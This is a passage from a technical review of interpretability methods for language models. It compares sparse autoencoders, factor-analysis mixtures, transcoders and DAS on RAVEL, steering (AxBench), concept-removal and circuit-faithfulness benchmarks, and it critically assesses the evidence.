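Karvonen also ran SAEBench on the SAEs he had trained from scratch, to compare the short fine-tune with full end-to-end training. The end-to-end SAE scored notably lower on RAVEL and several other SAEBench tests, although its cross-entropy was similar. Karvonen infers that end-to-end training may find fundamentally different latents that produce nearly the same output.

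This is the best available evidence on whether end-to-end training improves isolation, and it suggests that it doesn't. The end-to-end SAE here was also trained to reconstruct activations at its own layer, so the very large reconstruction errors of the GPT-2 dictionaries can't explain its low score. However, Karvonen used the same learning rate for every method, and that rate may have suited some better than others.

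### Could unshuffled data explain the result?

Karvonen's main hypothesis is that the end-to-end SAE performed poorly because its training data were not shuffled. Without shuffling, the tokens in a batch come from only a few texts and resemble one another. In this experiment, each batch was a single passage of 1,024 tokens.

But the SAE trained on squared error was given the same passages in the same order, so the lack of shuffling can explain the difference only if end-to-end training is more sensitive to it. That is possible, but Karvonen's own check offers little support. He fine-tuned TopK SAEs with batches of either 2 or 32 passages, and the batch size made only minor differences to their SAEBench scores. He tested only the short fine-tuning stage, not a full training run, so the hypothesis remains open.

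Karvonen also suggests that the tests may be flawed. SAEBench gives higher scores to latents that separate human concepts neatly, but the model's own representations could be more entangled. An end-to-end SAE might therefore describe the model more faithfully and still score lower.

This defence is fairly convincing for tests of how easily people can interpret latents. It is weaker for RAVEL, because RAVEL intervenes on the model and checks its answers. SAEBench's supervised rotation scores highly on this test, which shows that Gemma's activations contain subspaces that control one attribute while mostly sparing the others. A dictionary that can't separate these attributes is missing structure that interventions can use, although the attributes may still be entangled in ways that RAVEL doesn't test.

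### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, obtained much better scores than standard SAEs without using output loss. Their method divides the activation space into regions and describes each activation by its region and its position within that region. For region $k$,

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are a few directions along which activations vary around it, and $z$ gives the position along those directions. The remainder $\epsilon$ is noise that is independent across coordinates and can have a different variance in each. This model is called factor analysis when there is one region and a mixture of factor analysers when there are several.

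If $\Psi$ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances and $\pi_k$ is the share of activations in region $k$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_x \log \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(x \mid \mu_k,\; W_k W_k^{\top} + \Psi\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a normal distribution with the given mean and covariance. The loss is low when the regions fit the observed activations well. It doesn't depend on the later layers or on any labels.

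To run MIB's test, Shafran and colleagues assign each activation to its most likely region and learn a mask over the region's identity and the positions inside it. Learning the mask still requires labelled swaps, as it does for an SAE. The table compares their results with the scores they quote for earlier methods, at the best layer for each.

| Model and attribute | SAE | Neurons | Mixture | DAS | Gap closed by the mixture |
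|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, continent | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 112% |
| Gemma-2 2B, country | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 34% |
| Gemma-2 2B, language | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, continent | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 105% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, language | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 85% |

The mixture beats SAEs and principal components on every attribute, by about 4 to 16 points. It also beats neurons on every attribute except country in Gemma. These gains are large compared with any that output loss has produced on such a test.

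The mixture's lead over DAS on continent is not convincing, though. It is only 1.5 points in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama, which sampling error could easily produce. Some of the quoted scores also differ by up to two points from those in MIB. MIB reports 83 for DAS on continent in Llama, which would put DAS ahead of the mixture. On country and language, DAS leads in both models.

### Where the mixture's advantage comes from

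The regions are not essential to these results. A single factor analysis with the same number of directions scored the same on RAVEL as Shafran and colleagues' mixture. In Gemma, the centres of the regions were also enough by themselves, scoring 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. So either a few directions or a rough division into regions can capture as much of these attributes as the full mixture.

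A single factor analysis model is similar in form to DAS. In these experiments, it represents each activation by 10 or 20 numbers. Swapping some of them moves the base vector within a small fixed subspace, provided the base's reconstruction error is added back. The DAS subspace in MIB is much larger, with 288 dimensions in Gemma-2 2B. DAS learns its subspace from labelled swaps, while factor analysis finds one from how the activations vary together.

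Factor analysis may do better than principal components because it can attribute enormous variance in a single coordinate to noise and use its few directions for patterns that many coordinates share. The first principal component would point towards that coordinate even if it were unrelated to all the others. This difference might partly protect factor analysis from directions like $u$ in the earlier example, which are large but useless to later layers. But factor analysis would still represent a useless pattern if it were spread across many coordinates.

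The training data probably matter at least as much. For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained separate mixtures at every layer on MIB's training prompts for the three attributes. They used 25 or 50 regions and reported the best combination of settings. These mixtures only had to represent prompts about cities, whereas the SAEs in the comparison were trained on general text and have to represent everything in it. An SAE trained on the same prompts would be a fairer comparison.

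Judging by the results for multiple-choice questions, regions seem useful for some variables. On the position of the correct answer in Gemma, the mixture scored 80, compared with 35 for a single factor analysis and 39 for the centres alone. The mixture also scored well above the SAE (65), but below neurons with a mask (82) and DAS (92). In Llama, it scored only 71, below neurons (75) and principal components (74).

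### Changing how many latents are active

*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) instead varies the number of active latents in an SAE. A linear probe, trained on complexity ratings from a language model, predicts how complex a text is, and a TopK SAE uses between 20 and 320 latents depending on that prediction. The SAE still learns mainly from squared error, and nothing in its training makes it preserve the original model's predictions.

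At layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, this SAE scored 0.62 overall on RAVEL. It scored 0.60 for changing the target attribute, about twice what other SAEs achieved at similar sparsity, and 0.65 for preserving other attributes. Some SAEs matched or exceeded its overall score, but only with more than 1,000 active latents.

All of the SAEs in this comparison were trained on 250,000 activations, taken from the last token of each text. SAEBench's dictionaries were trained on 2,000 times as many. Variable sparsity may therefore help mainly when data are scarce, and it is unclear whether the advantage would persist with full training. Yao and colleagues didn't run DAS. SAEBench reports a supervised score for the same model, but using it to calculate a gap closure would be risky because Yao and colleagues describe choosing latents with probes, not with a trained mask.

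Matryoshka SAEs and BeFOND also raised RAVEL scores. None of these methods optimises the model's predictions, so better isolation doesn't require low output loss. The GPT-2 and Gemma experiments suggest that low output loss isn't sufficient either.

### Results by objective

The table compares each objective with a standard SAE, or with the same SAE before fine-tuning. When a GPT-2 entry has two percentages, they are for the country attribute at layers 1 and 5. "Above zero" and "below zero" mean that only the direction of the change is clear. A dash means there is no known result, though unpublished tests may exist.

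| Training objective | Model | Isolation score | Gap to DAS closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence only, end-to-end | GPT-2 small | Higher at layer 1, lower at layer 5 | 22%, −67% |
| KL divergence and later-layer errors | GPT-2 small | Higher at layer 1, lower at layer 5 | 31%, −67% |
| KL divergence and squared error throughout | Gemma-2 2B | Lower | Below zero |
| Short fine-tune on both losses, ReLU SAE | Gemma-2 2B | Higher | Above zero |
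| Short fine-tune on both losses, TopK SAE | Gemma-2 2B | Slightly lower | Below zero |
| Adapting the model to a frozen SAE | – | – | – |
| Choosing latents by gradient | – | – | – |
| Sparse connections between two SAEs | – | – | – |
| Preserving linear probes | – | – | – |
| Predicting a layer's output (transcoders) | – | – | – |
| Shortest description | – | – | – |
| Variational free energy (BeFOND) | Gemma-2 2B | Higher | – |
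| Squared error in nested groups (Matryoshka) | Gemma-2 2B | Higher | Above zero |
| Squared error with variable sparsity (AdaptiveK) | Gemma-2 2B | Higher | – |
| Likelihood of activations on task prompts (mixture) | Gemma-2 2B | Higher | 34% to 112% |
| Likelihood of activations on task prompts (mixture) | Llama-3.1 8B | Higher | 80% to 105% |

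## Do the new objectives give better steering and concept removal?

Training on output loss has improved some tests of concept removal and worsened others. Karvonen's short fine-tune raised two removal scores for TopK SAEs and lowered both for ReLU SAEs. Full end-to-end training did worse on both scores than training on squared error. Steering scores, which measure how well an experimenter can push the model to write about a chosen concept, depend heavily on which latents the experimenter picks. A better choice can nearly double the score of an unchanged SAE.

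### Pushing a latent instead of swapping it

The simplest way to steer with latent $f$ is to add a multiple of its decoder direction $w_f$ to the activation vector:

$$h^{*} = x + \alpha\, w_f .$$

Alternatively, the experimenter can clamp the latent, which means setting its activation to $\alpha$ whatever it was before, decoding, and adding the reconstruction error back. The error and all the other latents stay the same, so clamping amounts to

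$$h^{*} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, w_f .$$

The two methods are identical wherever the latent is inactive. Where it is already active, clamping pushes less.

An interchange intervention on one latent has the same form as clamping, with $\alpha$ replaced by the latent's value on a source input. That value occurs on real text, while steering often uses a value well above any the latent normally takes. The interchange test also requires the model to give one particular answer and to keep its answers about other attributes the same, whereas the steering test only requires fluent text that contains the concept.

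### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and 9B models. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept is therefore the description of an existing latent.

The steered model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Half of the instructions serve to pick the best strength, and the other half give the score. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($c$), for addressing the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

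$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets nothing.

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (low-rank adapters) | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
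| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and steers along the result. ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept by gradient descent through the frozen model, so that adding the direction makes texts with the concept more likely. It also trains the same direction to detect the concept. Of the methods in AxBench, ReFT-r1 is the most similar to DAS, although it learns from example texts instead of swaps. For prompting, another language model writes instructions to include the concept.

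Labels alone don't explain why ReFT-r1 does so much better than the SAE. A linear probe trained on the same labelled examples scored only 0.098 when used for steering. Wu and colleagues also used the examples to pick the SAE latent that best detects each concept, but this latent scored 0.157, slightly lower than the one with the matching description. ReFT-r1's advantage may come from training through the model's output, which would be encouraging for end-to-end SAEs. However, a simpler steering vector also trained through the output scored just 0.026, so such training isn't enough by itself.

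### Choosing latents by their effect

A description based on the texts that activate a latent need not match what the latent does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore select latents by an output score. They first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it should promote most. Then they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and look at whichever of those tokens now ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, the output score is the increase in

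$$\Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p .$$

One latent active on the word "primary" had an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it did nothing at first and then made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair had a score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write about a girl whose hair was "a mess".

Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave AxBench scores of 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and 0.470 at layer 31, roughly three times the scores reported in AxBench. But even without the filter, the latents scored higher in Arad and colleagues' rerun than in AxBench, at 0.293 and 0.387. The filter itself therefore raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rest of the improvement may come from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge.

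The filter also changes which concepts are in the test. The filtered score covers only concepts whose latents pass the filter, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all 500. If the remaining concepts are easier to steer towards, ReFT-r1 and LoRA would do better on them too. So the filtered SAE's 0.07 lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 doesn't show that the SAE is the better method.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They matched latents in the same model to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent gets the tag "baseball" if it is active mainly on posts with that tag. With these labels, steering did about as well as AxBench's LoRA on several of the sites, though still worse than prompting. They also filtered by output score, but this helped only modestly, so better descriptions seem to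 account for most of the improvement. The comparison with LoRA again mixes different concepts, and prompting also scored higher with the simpler labels.

Even a good label may cover only part of a concept. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing latents only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour is suboptimal. Latents whose directions are similar to that of a linear probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so steering a concept that is split across several latents may require using several of them.

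The steering strength a latent needs also depends on the layer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of latents at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model needed stronger steering than any tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. A fair comparison of training objectives would therefore use the same layer and the same rule for choosing latents, and tune the strength separately for each dictionary.

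### Steering scores by objective

AxBench and both replies use Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained without a causal objective, so their results provide a baseline for the newer objectives but don't test them.

**Likelihood of activations.** Shafran and colleagues tested the mixture model that did well on RAVEL. They steer by moving the activation part of the way towards the centre $\mu$ of a region:

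$$h^{*} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu .$$

The mixtures' median score was about twice that of SAE latents in Gemma-2 2B and about a third higher in Llama-3.1 8B, although one of the two Llama layers was an exception. ReFT-r1 and prompting still did better than the mixtures. The mixtures were trained on general text here, unlike in the RAVEL test, so they had no advantage from seeing the task's prompts.

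The intervention may explain some of the improvement. Moving towards a region's centre brings the vector closer to typical activations, while adding a large multiple of a decoder direction can move it far from them. Each method also steered towards descriptions of its own units, and a broad region such as "emotions" may be an easier target than a narrow latent. The scores can't be compared with AxBench's, because the model only had to continue the words "I think that" and the judge rated only concept and fluency.

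**Gradients.** As mentioned earlier, the gradient SAEs of Olmo and colleagues steered GPT-2 small better than standard SAEs did.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) propose an objective that trains the latents at each layer to predict the latents at the next, with KL divergence as the loss at the last layer. Their comparison includes standard and TopK SAEs, end-to-end SAEs, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders. Across eight models, the new objective produced stronger correspondences between latents in neighbouring layers. Those correspondences are close to what the loss rewards, so Kaneko and colleagues treat interventions and ablations as the main independent evidence.

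The steering test covers sentiment and truthfulness, and compares methods at strengths that change the output distribution by the same amount. This matters because the same nominal strength can have a much larger effect with one dictionary than with another. The test also replaces the activations with the dictionary's output at every layer, so reconstruction errors accumulate. Without a control for these errors, an end-to-end SAE could appear to steer better only because its reconstructions damage the text less.

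### Removing a concept

Amplifying one latent may be enough to steer a model toward a concept even if the model spreads that concept over many latents, but removing the concept requires finding all of them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore consider setting latents to zero a stronger test of whether a dictionary isolates a concept. SAEBench has two such tests, and both usually set 20 latents to zero.

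*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts from a biased classifier. If all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women, a linear classifier of professions will rely partly on gender. The experimenter zeroes the SAE latents most relevant to gender and measures how much better the classifier identifies professions on data where gender doesn't predict profession. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) checks whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier.

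The table shows the direction of the changes Karvonen reports for Gemma-2 2B. The first two columns compare SAEBench's dictionaries before and after the short fine-tune, and the last compares end-to-end training with training on squared error. A dash means he does not highlight a change.

| Test | TopK, fine-tuned | ReLU, fine-tuned | TopK, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | Better | Worse | Worse |
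| Targeted probe perturbation | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Sparse probing | – | Better | – |
| Unlearning | Worse | – | – |
| Feature absorption | – | – | Worse |

The changes for fine-tuned TopK SAEs were small and inconsistent. They were larger when Karvonen zeroed the best number of latents for each dictionary instead of 20, but the ReLU SAEs still got worse. When he trained TopK SAEs from scratch on unshuffled text and then applied the same fine-tune, both removal scores fell slightly. The improvement in the first column may therefore depend on how the SAE was trained before fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence for the objective.

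ReLU SAEs got better at sparse probing, which usually tests how well a single latent detects a concept, but worse at removal. Fine-tuning may have sharpened the best latent without reducing the number of others that carry information about the concept. If 30 latents carry some information about gender, for example, zeroing 20 still leaves 10 for the classifier to use, however well the best one detects gender. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

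SCR and TPP are also imperfect tests of an objective based on the model's predictions, because they never run the later layers. Training on KL divergence adapts the dictionary's output to those layers, which may use it differently than a linear classifier does. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the latents matter less to the model. The unlearning test does run the whole model, and the fine-tuned TopK SAEs did worse on it, so the choice of test can't explain all of the poor results.

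### Steering well without isolating anything

Suppose an activation vector stores a city's country on one coordinate (−1 for France, 1 for Japan) and its continent on another (−1 for Europe, 1 for Asia). Paris is $(-1,-1)$ and Tokyo is $(1,1)$. A dictionary has a single latent for both attributes, with decoder direction $(1,1)$. Adding twice this direction to Paris changes both coordinates and gives $(1,1)$, and the model writes fluently about Japan. A judge who looks for Japan in the text would give it the highest score.

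Swapping this latent in an interchange intervention for country also gives $(1,1)$. The country correctly changes to Japan, but the continent changes to Asia when it should have stayed Europe. The latent scores 100 for cause and 0 for isolation, and the average of 50 is no better than doing nothing. A dictionary with separate latents along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would score 100, because swapping only the first gives $(1,-1)$, which changes the country and keeps the continent.

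The separate latents could even be worse for steering. The vector $(1,-1)$ describes a city in both Japan and Europe, and a model in that state may write less coherent text. AxBench's ratings for fluency and instruction-following would penalise this, but it does not penalise a change of continent. Moving related attributes together therefore helps with steering but hurts on RAVEL, which tests whether they can be changed separately.

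A latent can also isolate an attribute but be useless for steering. If it carries only the country of the city just mentioned, amplifying it might change the answer to a question about the country but have no effect on the words the model produces after "In my experience,". Its output score would then be low, and it would be filtered out. Arad and colleagues found that latents in the first half of the network mostly have output scores near zero, and that those in the middle layers have both low output scores and low scores for how closely they track their input. They suggest that the middle latents play intermediate roles. A latent for a city's country could well be one of them, so the filter that helped SAEs on AxBench might discard the latents that a comparison with DAS needs.

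## Do the new objectives give better circuits?

Dictionary latents can explain a behaviour with far fewer parts than neurons can, but we know little about whether latents trained with a causal objective give better circuits than standard SAE latents. The best-controlled comparisons so far are between kinds of transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders score higher than per-layer ones, partly because they represent the model's computation in fewer steps. The higher score is misleading if the model actually takes the steps they leave out.

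### DAS does not produce a circuit

DAS doesn't show how a model computed a variable or how later layers turn it into an answer, so it can't serve as a baseline for circuits. MIB tests circuits in a separate track, which ranks methods for finding the components and connections that a model needs for a task. The methods Mueller and colleagues tested in that track select whole components (such as attention heads and MLPs), single neurons or connections between components, but not dictionary latents.

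To score a circuit $C$, an experimenter gives everything outside it the values from a counterfactual prompt. The metric $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right answer and of the answer to the counterfactual prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit. A circuit that preserves the whole difference scores 1. Because faithfulness depends on how large a circuit one allows, MIB measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and approximates two integrals over the share $k$ of connections in the circuit:

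$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk .$$

CPR should be high and CMD should be close to zero. A circuit that leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer might have a faithfulness of 1.2, which raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD. CMD is therefore the better score for explaining everything the model does on the task.

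The best method on average is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection. In one task, the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". On this task in Gemma-2 2B, the method's CMD was 0.04, compared with 0.69 for random circuits and 0.26 for a similar method that selects whole components.

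Comparing dictionaries fairly in this track would require a different measure of size. MIB counts a partly included component by the share of its neurons in the circuit. If latents were counted the same way, 100 latents from a dictionary of 32,768 would be about 0.3% of a component, while 100 neurons out of 512 would be about 20%. A wide dictionary would then seem to give smaller circuits just because it has more latents. For now, the relevant comparisons are between circuits of neurons, standard SAE latents and latents from the newer dictionaries.

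### Circuits made of SAE latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained standard SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer. Each activation vector is then an exact sum,

$$x = \sum_i z_i w_i + b + \epsilon ,$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $b$ is a bias and $\epsilon$ is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Since the sum is exact, rewriting the activations in this way doesn't change the model's output. Each latent becomes a node in a graph, and each $\epsilon$ becomes an error node.

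The next step is to estimate how much each node matters. Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of latent $i$ is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the first prompt with that latent at its value from the second. Measuring this for every latent would take too many runs, so Marks and colleagues use the approximation

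$$\text{effect of latent } i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,\big(z_i^{\text{second}} - z_i^{\text{first}}\big).$$

If the latent rises from 0 to 3 and the derivative is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1.5. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all latents at once. The estimate is poor in the earliest layers, so their experiments use gradients at ten points between the two values. They keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, then select connections in a similar way.

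Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They calculated faithfulness with the same formula as MIB, but set nodes outside the circuit to their average values. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it. Results seem to vary between circuits, though. The circuit they examined most closely, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21.

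They also measured completeness by removing the circuit and running everything else. If the circuit contains all the important parts, the rest of the model should fail at the task. Removing a few latents eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node still in place, while getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds.

The comparison with neurons has a problem, because one error node can contain as much information as a whole activation vector. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the faithfulness test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped the performance of any circuit. So the latents couldn't perform the task properly without the error nodes, even though the error nodes couldn't perform it alone. The SAEs left only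 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, which again shows that explained variance is a poor guide to causal importance.

The circuits were also useful for editing a classifier that was supposed to identify professions but relied on gender. Marks and colleagues removed the latents in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to the task, which raised its accuracy on balanced data from 62% to 88.5%. An idealised version of the same edit on neurons reached 75.5%.

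*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same faithfulness and completeness tests but finds the connections by sparse regression. In one circuit for judging whether sentences are grammatical, 82% of the learned coefficients were below 0.01, and five latents dominated the prediction. The method removes a connection by setting its coefficient to zero in a fitted linear approximation. This shows what the approximation depends on, which may differ from what the language model depends on. The paper improves the search for circuits, but its results don't show whether a different SAE objective would help.

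### Could lower output loss shrink the error nodes?

In theory, the new objectives should give better circuits. To first order, an error node contributes $g \cdot \epsilon$ to the metric, where $\epsilon$ is the dictionary's reconstruction error and $g$ is the metric's gradient with respect to the activation vector. Training on output loss limits the effect of $\epsilon$ on the model's predictions, whereas training on squared error limits its length.

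In the earlier example with one latent, training on squared error leaves an error node of length 1 that carries $v$, which the answer depends on. Training on KL divergence leaves an error node of length 10, but it has no effect, so the circuit doesn't need it.

Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes generally accounted for less of the total effect in circuits from qualitatively better SAEs, and they suggest using this share to measure an SAE's quality. However, their observation was informal and covered only standard SAEs. Karvonen expects that his short fine-tune on KL divergence may help with circuit analysis, but he didn't test it on circuits.

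The improvement might not be large, because a circuit uses many dictionaries at once, whereas an end-to-end SAE is usually trained with the rest of the model intact. Small errors can compound when all the error nodes are removed together, as happened when Chen and colleagues inserted seven SAEs into one model.

A dictionary can also be unfaithful when the error node is small. The earlier SAE moves the value of $v$ into the unused coordinate $w$, and later layers respond to the sum $v + w$. The original vector is $(u, v, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $(0, 0, v)$, so the error is $(u, v, -v)$, which contributes nothing to $v + w$. The circuit would therefore attribute the whole effect to the latent, although the latent points in a direction that the original model never uses.

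The verb experiment by Braun and colleagues is the closest thing to a circuit test of end-to-end training. It used the same four kinds of sentence in GPT-2 small, and its results were inconclusive. Each test covered a single layer, so the experiment didn't examine connections between latents.

### Transcoders and the greater-than task

Transcoders are attractive for circuit analysis because the weights between their latents are the same for every text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* tests whether these weights are informative by using them to work out what a latent represents, without reading any text that activates it. One latent in GPT-2 small received input from semicolons at the current token, and from surnames, years and an opening bracket at earlier ones. This led to the correct prediction that the latent responds to semicolons in lists of citations, such as "(Poeck,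 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

The paper then compares latents with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier research found that MLP 10, near the end of GPT-2 small, is important for this. The paper ranks that MLP's neurons, and the latents of its transcoder, by how much their activations vary over 100 such prompts. It keeps the top $k$ and sets the others to zero.

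With fewer than 24 units, latents preserved more of the model's performance than neurons did. The most variable latents responded to years in certain ranges and promoted the years that followed. But adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, perhaps because it promoted all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't recover all of the model's performance.

This is encouraging evidence that a transcoder can give a sparser description than neurons. But it comes from one MLP and one task, and the paper calls for more systematic tests. The ranking may also have disadvantaged both kinds of unit, since a unit can vary a lot without affecting the answer. The experiment didn't include an SAE, so it doesn't show whether imitating the MLP's computation gave better circuits than reconstructing its output would have.

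### Tracing a circuit through a whole model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the MLPs of a language model with a cross-layer transcoder to form a "replacement model". The transcoders had up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents matched the original less often.

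A replacement model that disagrees with the original on half the prompts can't reliably explain the original's answers. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. These corrections force the outputs to match exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. But they also make each latent's input a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph.

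Two scores measure how much of a graph the latents explain. Both use the absolute value of each contribution, scaled so that the contributions to each node add up to 1.

- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the answer. It is unrelated to the completeness test of Marks and colleagues.
- The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt without reaching an error node.

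Suppose the answer depends on latent B, B on latent A, and A on a token, and an error node supplies 20% of the input at each step. The completeness score is 0.8, and the replacement score is $0.8^3 = 0.51$. If another dictionary removed one step but had the same error share at each remaining step, completeness would stay at 0.8 and replacement would rise to $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

In one pair of example graphs, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. In a pair for another prompt, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

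These figures fit the simple chain surprisingly well, since $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$. The per-layer transcoders would reach 0.56 if their paths were 2.3 steps long instead of 3.7. Most of the difference in replacement scores could therefore come from shorter paths, although the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. The higher score is an improvement only if the shorter paths reflect how the model actually computes.

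### Checking the graphs by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs on the original model. One latent's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well what happened to the second when they removed the first (rank correlation of 0.72). A latent's influence on the output also predicted the effects of removing it better than the size of its activation did.

They then made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects on later activations. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries matched the original model's outputs more often, but they predicted the direction of intervention effects slightly less accurately and the size much less accurately.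 A better output match is therefore weak evidence of a more faithful circuit.

Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out some of the most interesting computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the token "B" but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because the important computation happened in attention. DAS does well on a closely related task in MIB, finding the position of the correct option. A transcoder circuit can thus have a high replacement score and still omit a variable that DAS can locate.

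### Why a cross-layer transcoder may skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders can shorten paths by merging repeated steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven latents for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer graph has Copenhagen latents only in layer 1. But cross-layer transcoders can also replace several steps that the model really performs with a single latent.

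*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a network whose mechanism is known. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and answers "true" if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second layer computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, $e$ and $g$ are 1 and the others are zero, so $i = 1$ and the answer is "true".

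With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, where four latents each activated for one combination of inputs whose answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Four others activated when one of the two pairs matched. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second layer read the intermediate values, as the real network does.

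The cross-layer transcoder matches the network on all 16 possible inputs, but it can give the wrong result when an experimenter changes an intermediate step. Suppose the experimenter sets $e$ to zero after the first layer has run on $(1,-1,1,-1)$. The real network now computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0+0+1+0-1) = 0$, so its answer changes. The transcoder still predicts $i = 1$, because its first-layer latents have already written the answer.

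The training loss favours this shortcut because an active latent can write to more layers with little or no extra penalty. With a TopK encoder there is no extra penalty, as a latent counts once however many layers it writes to. Other encoders use a penalty that grows with the length of all the latent's decoder vectors joined together. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, while two separate latents would have a total length of 2. For 26 layers, the joined vector has length of about 5.1, while 26 separate latents would have a total length of 26.

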